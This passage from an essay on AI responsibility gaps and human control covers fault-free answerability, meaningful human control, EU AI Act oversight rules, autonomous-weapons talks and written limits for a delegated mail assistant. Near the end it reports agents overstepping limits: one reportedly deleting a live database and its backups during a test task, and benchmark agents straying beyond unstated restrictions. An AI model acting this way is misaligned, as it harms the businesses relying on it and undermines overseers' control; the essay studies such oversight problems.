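Matthias's argument about knowledge is his least convincing. He grants that a manufacturer may know how its lifts perform on average, for example that 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance. But he says this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. Yet people often blame each other on the basis of such knowledge. A drunk driver can be blamed even though he does not know that he will hit anyone, because he knows that he is much more likely to than he should be.

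In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs challenges those who worry about the gap to explain why a machine's autonomy should excuse anyone. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), which criticises Königs, quotes him as writing that anyone whose negligence leads an autonomous system to cause harm "clearly is blameworthy". This seems right, and it removes many supposed gaps, but it doesn't help with the leak, because nobody was negligent.

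Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, rejects the premise about control. He argues that commanders control whether such weapons inflict harm, and that a superior can be responsible because she is in command. The head of the group commands her assistant in this sense, since she can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. But if this counts as controlling the leak, then a person can control an event that she had no reason to expect or prevent. Matthias would probably say that this is not the kind of control that makes blame fair.

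Other critics deny that responsibility requires control. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) reports two such arguments. Santoro and colleagues observe that the law already holds people liable for some things they could not control. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers' professional role makes them responsible for the machines they build. Johnson also objects that the argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible treats a machine's design as if it determined who is responsible, when people decide both what to build and whom to hold responsible for it.

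Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He rejects the fixed test in Matthias's first premise because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. The practice may well adapt, but that would not show that the change was right, and Matthias's concern was that blaming someone who lacked control would be unjust.

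Porter (2021) gives a more detailed alternative in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. In one case, a care-home robot helps residents stand up. A resident states his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running loudly outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and injure him. Porter accepts that nobody had the necessary control or knowledge at that moment. But she traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate, which involved both the people who used the robot and those who designed and approved it.

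Porter treats blame as a separate question. These people deserve it if they were negligent or if their purpose in delegating did not morally justify the risk. The second condition puts the head of the group in a harder position than the other critics do. To avoid blame, she would have to give careful instructions and also show that saving herself several hours a week justified a risk to a collaborator who had probably never agreed to it.

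Königs allows that gaps can arise when nobody was careless or malicious, but he denies that they are much cause for concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar view held by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same from machines whose makers keep the risk as low as technologically feasible. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcoming some gaps because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option is terrible.

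Champagne replies that Königs contradicts himself, because a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This argument depends too much on the term "responsibility gap". If Matthias had written about "harms without a culprit" instead, it would be an open question whether each of them was a problem.

Champagne's point about deterrence is better. If blame discourages people from causing harm, we lose a deterrent when we can't blame them. But Königs's view still lets us blame careless people, so most of the deterrent survives. Champagne answers that a truly autonomous robot's choices have no causal link to its maker, so nobody could trace them to the maker's carelessness. He means a robot with something like free will, however, which he says nobody has built. The mail assistant is nothing like that, because its maker's training and its owner's instructions influence everything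 it sends.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to the comparison with bridges on more practical grounds. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but people are still arguing about the standards for AI. Until those standards are settled, it will often be hard to establish that nobody was careless, which the story of the leak assumed.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

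The philosopher Maximilian Kiener accepts that the head of the group may be blameless, but argues that she still owes the collaborator an answer. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability, using "strict" in its legal sense to mean that no fault is required.

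Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today, but could not, has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them. Kiener applies this to Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child despite doing everything his duty of care required. The purpose of that care was to keep people safe, which the driver can no longer achieve, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be.

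Kiener thinks the man owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of what he did. He should certainly not tell them that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The account can be short. If everyone already knows he was not at fault, "I did my best, but I failed" may be nearly enough.

Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver should do, not as a proof. One rival explanation is that the parents may be entitled to question the driver because they need to find out whether he was at fault. Once they know he wasn't, anything more he does for them might be kindness rather than something he owes them. Kiener's view is more persuasive if one thinks the driver would wrong the parents by refusing to speak to them even after they know this.

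Kiener expects AI to leave too many people responsible, not too few. He imagines an automated car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when fog seems to clear. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed are answerable too. Someone who designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation is not, because that system played no part in causing the crash.

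The head of the group and the maker of the assistant would both owe the collaborator an answer about the leak. Baum and colleagues also think having several responsible people is manageable, since it only requires deciding whom to ask first. They may be too optimistic. If the maker, the tester and the user each truthfully explain that they were careful, the collaborator may still not understand how his result got out.

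### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker would deny that the lorry driver is answerable for the harm. Shoemaker separates answerability from two other kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) disputes this division. In Shoemaker's view, people answer for their judgement. A person is answerable for a harm if she still endorses her reason for acting as she did, or if it makes sense for her to review and change how she decides. The driver had no reason to hit anyone, and he has nothing to change in how he decides.

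Shoemaker adds that a person cannot answer for something unless she had access to the reasons against it. Access requires the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so. When the assistant wrote to the conference organiser, the head of the group had no such opportunity. Even if she had been reading along, she would have seen nothing wrong.

Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but he distinguishes two kinds: the chance to notice and respond to a reason at the moment of action, and the earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. When the head of the group blocked the manuscripts folder, she was already responding to the reasons against leaking her collaborator's work. Baum and colleagues adopt this reply and add that she has the same opportunity whenever she reviews the log and revises her instructions, even if she finds nothing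 to correct.

The reply suits delegated systems well because it places responsibility at the time when the principal has some control. It probably defeats the claim that the head of the group had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against the leak. But Shoemaker could reply that the head had the opportunity and used it properly. She can explain her precautions to anyone who asks, and nobody can learn anything about her judgement from the leak. On this view, she answers for her precautions and not for the leak. (*Strict Moral Answerability* also defends the idea against the charge that it is a contradiction in terms.) The collaborator might not care about the difference, since he would ask her the same questions either way.

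A second difficulty is that the result depends on how one describes the harm. The head of the group had a duty to guard against the leak if it is described as a breach of confidence, but it is less clear that anyone had such a duty if it is described as two flatmates combining harmless remarks. Baum and colleagues allow her to reply that her role did not require her to prevent a particular harm. For a really new kind of harm, everyone might be able to say this, and then nobody could fairly be held responsible.

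Their account also covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it applies to agents that negotiate with each other or to a principal that is an institution. This limit is serious because companies and public agencies run many of the systems that can do the most harm.

### What the collaborator gets

On Baum and colleagues' account, the collaborator has a right to an explanation from the head of the group. A stranger who reads about the leak has no such right, because the head's duty of confidence did not protect him. She owes the collaborator an answer even if she cannot work out why the assistant mentioned June. If she has no better reply, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise.

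Kiener disagrees with Matthias about whether the duty to explain requires control. Matthias counted both being able to explain oneself when asked and being a fair target of resentment or praise as meanings of responsibility, and he made control a condition of each. Kiener drops that condition for the duty to explain. His view also meets part of Sparrow's demand, since Sparrow wrote that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, but it does not identify anyone to punish.

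The answer does not close the culpability gap that Matthias described. If the head of the group shows that she was as careful as her role required, the collaborator has no grounds to resent her.

A right to an answer is also less useful when the other party can ignore it without consequence. In 2023, Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap would mean tackling companies such as Google and Apple. The collaborator can speak to the head of the group in person, but he may be able to contact the company that made the assistant only through a support form.

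The answer also does not compensate him for someone else publishing first. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. They identify people he could ask to pay, but do not say whether any of them should.

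## The view that a person must be able to step in while the system runs

Many lawyers, campaigners and officials argue that a person must be able to step in while the system runs, because they want somebody to be able to prevent a harm, not just answer for it afterwards. Some want that person to approve every important action, but most ask only that the person can override the system in time. Either arrangement could stop an assistant from sending an unpublished manuscript to a stranger, provided that someone is paying attention, but neither would have stopped the leak to the two flatmates, because both messages looked harmless.

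### What a person can add during the run

Circumstances can change after the principal gives her instructions. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then only civilians again. A commander who selects the bus as a target in the morning may be acting lawfully, yet a weapon that strikes it in the afternoon may kill commuters even though it has not malfunctioned. Someone who learns that the soldiers have got off can save the passengers if there is still a way to call off the attack.

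For this case, however, the ICRC recommends setting a limit beforehand by restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. Orders can go out of date, but narrowing them in advance may sometimes be a better remedy than having a person watch the system.

Other judgements depend on the particular case. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether it would be excessive depends on who is in the street and how much the target matters that day. Soldiers may also be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks.

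Civilian officials make similar judgements when they decide whether a rule fits an unusual applicant. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) quotes a Council of Europe study's claim that discretion is one of the elements of decision-making that nobody can automate. This now looks too strong, since a language model can read a student's letter and take her father's illness into account, which a form with fixed boxes could not. The argument is more convincing as a claim that, when a case calls for discretion, a person should exercise it and be able to defend the result.

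Finally, the person affected may have a right to a human decision. Koulu (2020) collects several versions of this idea in *Human Control over Automation*. John Danaher holds that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Mireille Hildebrandt wants to protect the aspects of a person that cannot be computed, and stresses that people must be able to contest automated decisions. Koulu observes that legal scholars often treat the human element as indispensable without saying much about why.

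This argument would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do. Its weight depends on the decision, and Koulu contrasts search results with rulings on refugee status. It also doesn't always require that a person be able to step in while the system runs. A student whom the mail assistant turned away could get a human decision on Monday, when the head of the group reads her complaint, but a person killed by a weapon cannot appeal. The right to a human decision therefore supports control during operation mainly where the harm is irreversible or an appeal would come too late.

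### From individual attacks to "meaningful" control

The best-known demand of this kind came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons. In 2013 the British government was saying that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what this meant and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

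"Meaningful" rules out an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and "individual attacks" rules out one general order for a whole campaign. Later that year, the group explained that the people responsible should know enough about the target area and the weapon's likely effects, that a person should have to start each attack by a deliberate act, and that those who decide should be accountable for the outcome.

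None of this requires anyone to steer the weapon after launch. If a missile takes two minutes to reach a known target, a well-informed decision to fire it could satisfy the demand. How often a person must decide depends on what counts as one attack. If it means a single strike, a person decides on each strike, but if it means a day's search of a valley by a group of drones, a person decides once and the drones may strike a dozen times. Campaigners need the narrower meaning for the phrase to guarantee human judgement about each target.

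### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a general definition of meaningful human control, which applies to cars and hospital software as well as weapons. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person controls what she does if her behaviour comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two requirements into conditions on systems made up of people and machines.

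The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons had been different. Suppose the mail assistant forwards a conference programme to a stranger. Whether it tracks the head's reasons in this respect depends on whether it would have held the message back had the attachment been a confidential draft. If it would have sent the draft too, it fails the condition, even though nothing went wrong on this occasion.

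The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. The same person must be in a position to understand both. A company could fail this condition if its engineers understood the product but regarded the consequences as someone else's responsibility, while the manager who accepted responsibility did not understand how it worked.

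Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action from remote ones. A driver's intention to turn left now is close to the action. Her plan to be home by seven is more remote, and her wish to arrive without hurting anyone is more remote still. Other people have remote reasons too, such as a city's interest in safe streets. An ordinary car responds very well to its driver's close reasons, even when she is drunk. A car that refuses to run a red light responds less to those and more to the remote reasons she shares with other people. By this standard, reducing a driver's direct control can increase meaningful human control over the car.

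The theory therefore doesn't require a person to be present at each decision. Tracking can succeed because the designers did their work well, and tracing can lead back to one of them. A person's presence also isn't enough for control, as Wood's example of the button-pressing operator showed.

In the week of declined meetings, for example, each refusal tracked the group head's close reason, to keep her calendar clear, but together the refusals defeated a remote one, to train students. Having her approve each refusal would probably not have helped.

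Those who hold that a person must be able to step in can still use the theory if they add the premise that a machine cannot track the relevant reasons as circumstances change unless a person is there to help. This premise is plausible for a weapon in a crowded town but much less so for a car at a red light. It may also become less plausible as machines improve, so it gives the view weaker support than a principle would. The theory also leaves open the hard question of whose reasons the car should track when the driver's conflict with the city's.

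### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to select staff and that agencies use to decide on benefits. The mail assistant is probably not high-risk, but it might become so if the head of the group had it rank applicants for a research post.

The article requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

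- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, nobody has to approve each decision. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

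Companies were originally due to comply from August 2026. Amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 writes into law the idea that a person must be able to step in. But it sets no minimum time per decision, and an overseer who can override a system may never do so. Koulu examined the EU policy papers that preceded the Act and complained that they ignored established research on how poorly people control automation. She also warned that once the law treats human oversight as a safeguard, it becomes harder to argue that such oversight does not work.

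### The weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block one. Recent drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners had wanted. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) page for the 2026 sessions lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

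GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the group of government experts that ran the negotiations, called for human judgement and control to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Most of the measures it listed for this were limits set beforehand on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Others applied while a weapon was operating. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and states should ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms.

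Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy that measure. Someone who holds that a person must be able to step in could not accept this, because nobody could step in during that hour. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that, at consultations in January 2026, one delegation wanted to ban any system that did not allow for meaningful human control or its context-appropriate successor.

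The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Their chair told a preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them, according to a transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page. Austria regretted that a few delegations had caused deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form. In the session just before the experts adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

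The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the chair, the definition covers a weapon if the people planning an attack give it a general class of targets and the weapon finds the members itself. If the planners have picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation, the weapon may fall outside the definition. On that reading, a single human choice can cover every vehicle in the formation, which again raises the question of what counts as an individual attack.

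Aurel Sari raises another difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it, and a weapon somewhere else may fire, in combinations that change from attack to attack. Sari argues that people can't always tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon system. It would be just as hard to tell in advance who needs to be able to stop it.

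Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At the review conference in November, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The law of war still applies to these weapons, but the talks have not yet added a binding requirement that a person be able to stop one.

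### A person who only lends legitimacy

The main objection to this view is that a person in the loop may make a system look controlled without controlling it. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", in which a person merely rubber-stamps an otherwise automated process.

Wagner discusses drivers of partly self-driving cars, border police and social media moderators. Studies he cites found that drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car, and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds. Wagner suggests that the driver is there partly to reassure the public and to be liable if the car crashes.

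The border police use software that searches passenger records and social media data for possible criminals. An EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that officers get much longer to assess the software's suggestions. In theory they can ignore a suggestion, but he thinks they very rarely do, partly because the police use the searches to check whether the software is targeting the right people, and an officer who skips a search leaves the system without a result.

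Such an officer can even weaken the traveller's legal protection. European data protection rules restrict decisions that a machine makes alone if they have serious effects on someone. Wagner points out that these rules may not apply once a person approves the machine's output, however briefly she checks it. The EU's highest court later narrowed this loophole, ruling in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

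Ben Green makes the broader case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies also do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial software and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the software at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

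Adding a competent person to a competent machine does not necessarily make things better. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the assumption that it will to a habit they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists, first published by Paul Fitts in 1951, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who worry about a machine's weaknesses add a human who is supposed to have the missing strengths, but the combination has problems that neither the human nor the machine would have had alone.

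Suppose software decides 5% of cases wrongly, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the cases she examines properly. If she examines every case properly and overturns no correct decisions, the error rate falls to 1%. If she examines only one case in ten, because the software is nearly always right, it falls only to 4.6%. If she examines every case but also wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions, it rises to 5.75%, which is worse than the software alone.

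Real reviewers may do better or worse than this, and measurements of how well people monitor machines vary. Wagner notes that automated cars tend to misidentify objects, whereas human drivers tend to lose concentration. A driver who supervises an automated car must therefore concentrate for long periods, which people do badly, to catch mistakes she would rarely make herself and can hardly predict.

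Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person in the loop is for; they do not conclude that people should leave it. The person might be there to correct errors, slow the process down, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or be accountable. These jobs call for different people and powers. An official who listens sympathetically to a rejected applicant may do something for his dignity even if she cannot change the result, but she is useless for catching errors. If a law requires only "human oversight", an agency can appoint such an official and say that it has dealt with both dignity and errors.

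### Time, authority and training

Defenders can reply that these are examples of badly arranged control. Nobody should expect much of an officer who has 12 seconds, no reason to disagree with the software and little idea of how it fails, so the remedy is to change her working conditions.

Time is the most expensive of these. If a proper review takes six minutes, 2,000 cases need 200 hours, or 25 people for a working day. An agency that bought software to save staff will not want to pay for that. It could instead hold back only the decisions that would do serious or lasting harm until someone has reviewed them. Similarly, the head of the group could let the assistant book meetings freely but have it hold every message with an attachment until she has checked it. This works only if the system can identify the serious cases, or if a crude rule, such as "anything with an attachment", catches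 nearly all of them.

Giving overseers authority costs less money but may meet more resistance. Overseers need the power to reject the software's output, and they must not be punished for using that power. If managers count each disagreement as a delay or a spoiled result, overseers will learn to agree with the software. An agency could record how often overseers reject the output and whether they were right. If they almost never reject it, the software may be very good, or they may be approving its output without checking. The agency could test for this by inserting some cases with known errors and seeing who notices.

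The experts' December 2025 draft asked states to train operators in what a weapon can and cannot do, give them interfaces they can understand, and reduce automation bias. Such training helps an overseer who has time to use it. It probably does less against automation bias, because a tired person who knows about the bias can still give in to it. Crootof and colleagues look for better models in railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have had some success in treating people, equipment and organisation as one system. An operator in such a system needs an early enough warning, a practised response and enough colleagues to share the work.

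These replies answer Wagner's criticism in many offices. A defender can also accept Green's demand for evidence, but doing so makes the view more demanding. If tests show that nobody can step in effectively, the principal can no longer add a nominal overseer and has to slow the system down, narrow its task or stop using it.

Requiring that a person be able to step in would have serious drawbacks for some systems. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 count of more than thirty countries that had air, rocket and missile defences with human-supervised automatic modes. When a rocket is incoming, the supervisor may have only seconds to judge a target. A driver would also be less safe if her car's emergency brake waited for her consent.

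A defender could make an exception for the brake because it does one simple thing, engineers have tested it thoroughly, and a mistaken stop is usually less harmful than a collision. These are good reasons, but they also support trusting limits that people set in advance, which Wood thinks can be enough control.

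## The view that limits set beforehand can be control enough

People trust an emergency brake to act without their consent because engineers decided beforehand what it would do. Wood extends this idea to weapons, arguing that a machine no one can recall can still be under meaningful human control if its user fixed in advance where, when and against what it would act. Baum and colleagues also place much of the principal's control before the system runs, but they require her to write down her reasons as well as her limits, and to revise both after reading what the system did.

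### The thermostat and the tank hunter

Wood starts with his office thermostats. The ordinary one cannot register that a guest's medical condition is a reason to turn up the heating. If the owner forgets to turn it up and the guest falls ill, Wood thinks that the owner has neglected the guest but that it would be odd to say he had lost control of the thermostat.

Wood makes the case harder by supposing that the owner of the learning thermostat can change its settings only early in the morning, so it is too late to change them when the guest arrives. He reaches the same verdict, because the owner could have thought of the visit in the morning.

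Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail their tracking condition, because such weapons cannot respond to all the moral reasons of the people behind them. Wood replies that thermostats cannot do so either, that international law does not require it of weapons, and that the people who use the weapons have to do the moral thinking.

His main military example is a weapon that hunts tanks using radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Its user can deal with this weakness without watching the weapon:

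- The hardware sets some limits. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.
- The user chooses the place and time. She can keep the weapon away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. She can also program it to switch off after an hour.
- She sets the conditions for firing. She can require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence the weapon needs, or load a list of markings it must never strike.

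Each limit rules out some things the weapon could do. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He thinks people must be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop.

Suppose a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 sends an autonomous weapon there at night, and it hits a bulldozer. Wood holds that the weapon was still under control. The soldier knew this could happen and took precautions, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. He did not control the outcome, but nobody fully controls where a bullet ends up either.

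This is a good reply to anyone who equates control with the ability to intervene. But Wood's standard for control is sometimes very low. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his weapon and is using it criminally. Elsewhere he requires users to know a system well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do, and the man firing into the air has no idea where his bullets will land. The second standard is better, because meeting the first would not reassure people nearby.

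Controlling a weapon is also not the same as being responsible for all its effects. Wood (2024) wrote that in almost all cases some human is responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Matthias could accept the claim about the decision and still dispute the claim about its consequences.

### Extending a will or handing it over

Wood calls the tank hunter a "will-extending" system, because the soldier decides what he wants and uses the machine to get it. With a "will-offloading" system, people hand that decision over to the machine. His main example is software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets. The software cannot fire anything, and an officer makes the final choice. But the recommendation comes first, so it influences the officer's later thinking. An officer who trusts the software more than himself will tend to defer to it, and Wood describes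 people in this position as "meat-robots pressing buttons".

On this account, approving every strike does not guarantee that an officer has any control, and a soldier may have a good deal of control over a weapon he cannot reach. The border guards with 12 seconds per traveller would probably count as offloading their judgement, even though each of them makes the final decision.

Wood accepts that some decision-support software improves people's judgment, and he presents the distinction as only a first look. The distinction seems to depend more on how people use a system than on what the system is. The same mail assistant could extend the will of a professor who has told it exactly whom to turn away, and let another professor avoid deciding for herself.

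### Good faith and vague goals

Wood assumes throughout that the people who build and use these systems act in good faith, meaning at least that they try to obey the law. If they don't, he says, no rules will matter and there is no point in discussing control.

Wood's assumption is reasonable if the question is whether limits set beforehand *can* amount to control, but it doesn't help much in judging how often they will. Most rules are written for people who comply some of the time. A commander may sincerely want to spare civilians and still enlarge the grid square when he is short of time, just as the managers in Loi and Spielkamp's example pressed a personnel officer to use unsuitable software without meaning any harm.

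A second difficulty, unrelated to motives, is that an instruction can leave unclear what the person wants. The order for D-14 leaves the weapon to find the armoured vehicles, but whether something is an armoured vehicle does not depend on what the soldier wants, and afterwards everyone can agree that the bulldozer was a mistake. Suppose instead that the head of the research group tells her assistant to "decline low-priority requests". *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and context are not enough to determine which actions the user intended. Her instruction fits this definition, because a student's question about a thesis chapter may be low priority for her as someone chasing a grant but central to her job as a supervisor. Whichever reading the assistant acts on, it settles a question she left open,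 so by Wood's own distinction she has handed over part of the decision.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what agents do with instructions like this. They built 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied the wording of each in 32 ways without changing the correct action. Some versions named the exact object to change, and others used phrases such as "the old one", which fitted several. In the runs where the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named a unique target, and 8.6% of the time when the target was least certain. Vagueness about what the user wanted done lowered this rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

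The agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. Two of the three models were small, and stronger models may guess better or ask more often.

These results partly support Wood. Naming the target helped more than explaining the purpose, as his emphasis on limits would suggest. But his argument covers only what the user has fixed, and agents without a fixed target mostly picked a plausible one and went ahead.

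Wood recognizes part of the problem. He says in a footnote that programs should not be open-ended, because responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time. But an assistant that handles general correspondence has no obvious equivalent to a limit of place, such as a grid square. Wood also excludes systems that learn in the field, which seems to rule out his own learning thermostat if it keeps learning in the office.

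Software permissions can set some of these limits in advance. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that constraining everything an agent might do is difficult, but constraining which resources it can reach is easier. It describes permissions that expire at a set time, hold only under certain conditions, or need the approval of several people. For example, the head of a group could give an automated assistant access to her calendar until Friday, but no access to any folders.

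Ji and colleagues describe a case where such a limit was missing. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Credentials that worked only in the test environment would probably have prevented this. But permissions cannot determine which students the assistant should turn away, because it must be allowed to decline meetings to do its job.

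### What goes into a normative agenda

Baum and colleagues want the principal to write down what permissions leave out. They call the result a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content. A first version for the mail assistant might read:

- Purposes: Answer routine mail within one working day. Fill the available meeting slots with useful meetings. If speed and accuracy conflict, choose accuracy.
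- Authorisation boundaries: The assistant may send replies and may book or decline meetings. It may not attach files, delete mail or agree to interviews. It has no access to the manuscripts folder.
- Considerations: Collaborators share results with the group before publication and rely on its discretion. Journalists deserve a courteous answer, even when the answer is no.
- Escalation triggers: Ask before replying if a message mentions unpublished results, illness or a complaint, or if the sender's identity is in doubt.

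According to Baum and colleagues, the head's roles supply many of the entries as defaults. The confidentiality rule comes with her place in the university, and the freedom to turn journalists away comes with being a researcher. Further facts can override a default. For example, she loses the freedom to decline a journalist if he turns out to be a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. Because no list could anticipate every such fact, Baum and colleagues ask her only to record the reasons she can state now and to mark the points on which she is still undecided.

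Software engineers have proposed something similar for more practical reasons. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that teams bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts and tool settings. They would put these decisions in a written delegation policy, which also covers how the team will check the agent and how the policy will change.

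There is good evidence that the authorisation boundaries are worth setting. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, each with four different harnesses, the software that surrounds a model, manages its context and runs its tools. When the instructions were complete, the agents kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, the agents finished about as many tasks (77.5%, compared with 77.0% under complete instructions) but stayed within the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs.

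Nobody had told the agents about the limits, and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, so the low figure does not show disobedience. But a user who checked only whether the work was finished would have noticed nothing wrong. Nor could she have relied on the agents to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if the agents had received complete instructions whenever they asked a question, compliance would have risen only to 9.4%.

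Escalation triggers bring a person back during the run, on terms she set beforehand. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) treats an agent's authority as an envelope. The agent acts inside it, asks at the boundary, and outside it either hands the matter to a person or does nothing. When it is uncertain whether an action falls inside, the agent may act only if

Pr(the action is authorised) ≥ *α*(severity),

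where the threshold *α* never falls as the possible harm grows. The head might set it at 80% for booking a room and 99% for promising a collaborator's data. If the assistant puts the probability at 95%, it can book the room but has to ask about the data.

The test is weak if the probability comes from the model's own judgement, because a confident misreading will pass. Asking more often is not a full solution. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that escalating too often or too vaguely erodes users' trust. If the head got forty questions a day, she would soon stop reading them or go back to answering her own mail.

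### A week of refusals

The first version of the agenda doesn't mention students. Suppose the head has 18 meeting slots in a week. By the Friday before, 20 collaborators, journalists and administrators have asked for one. The assistant books 17 of them and declines three whose topics are peripheral. During the week, ten students write, most of them hoping to talk within a day or two. One gets the last slot. The other nine get a polite note saying, accurately, that the week is full.

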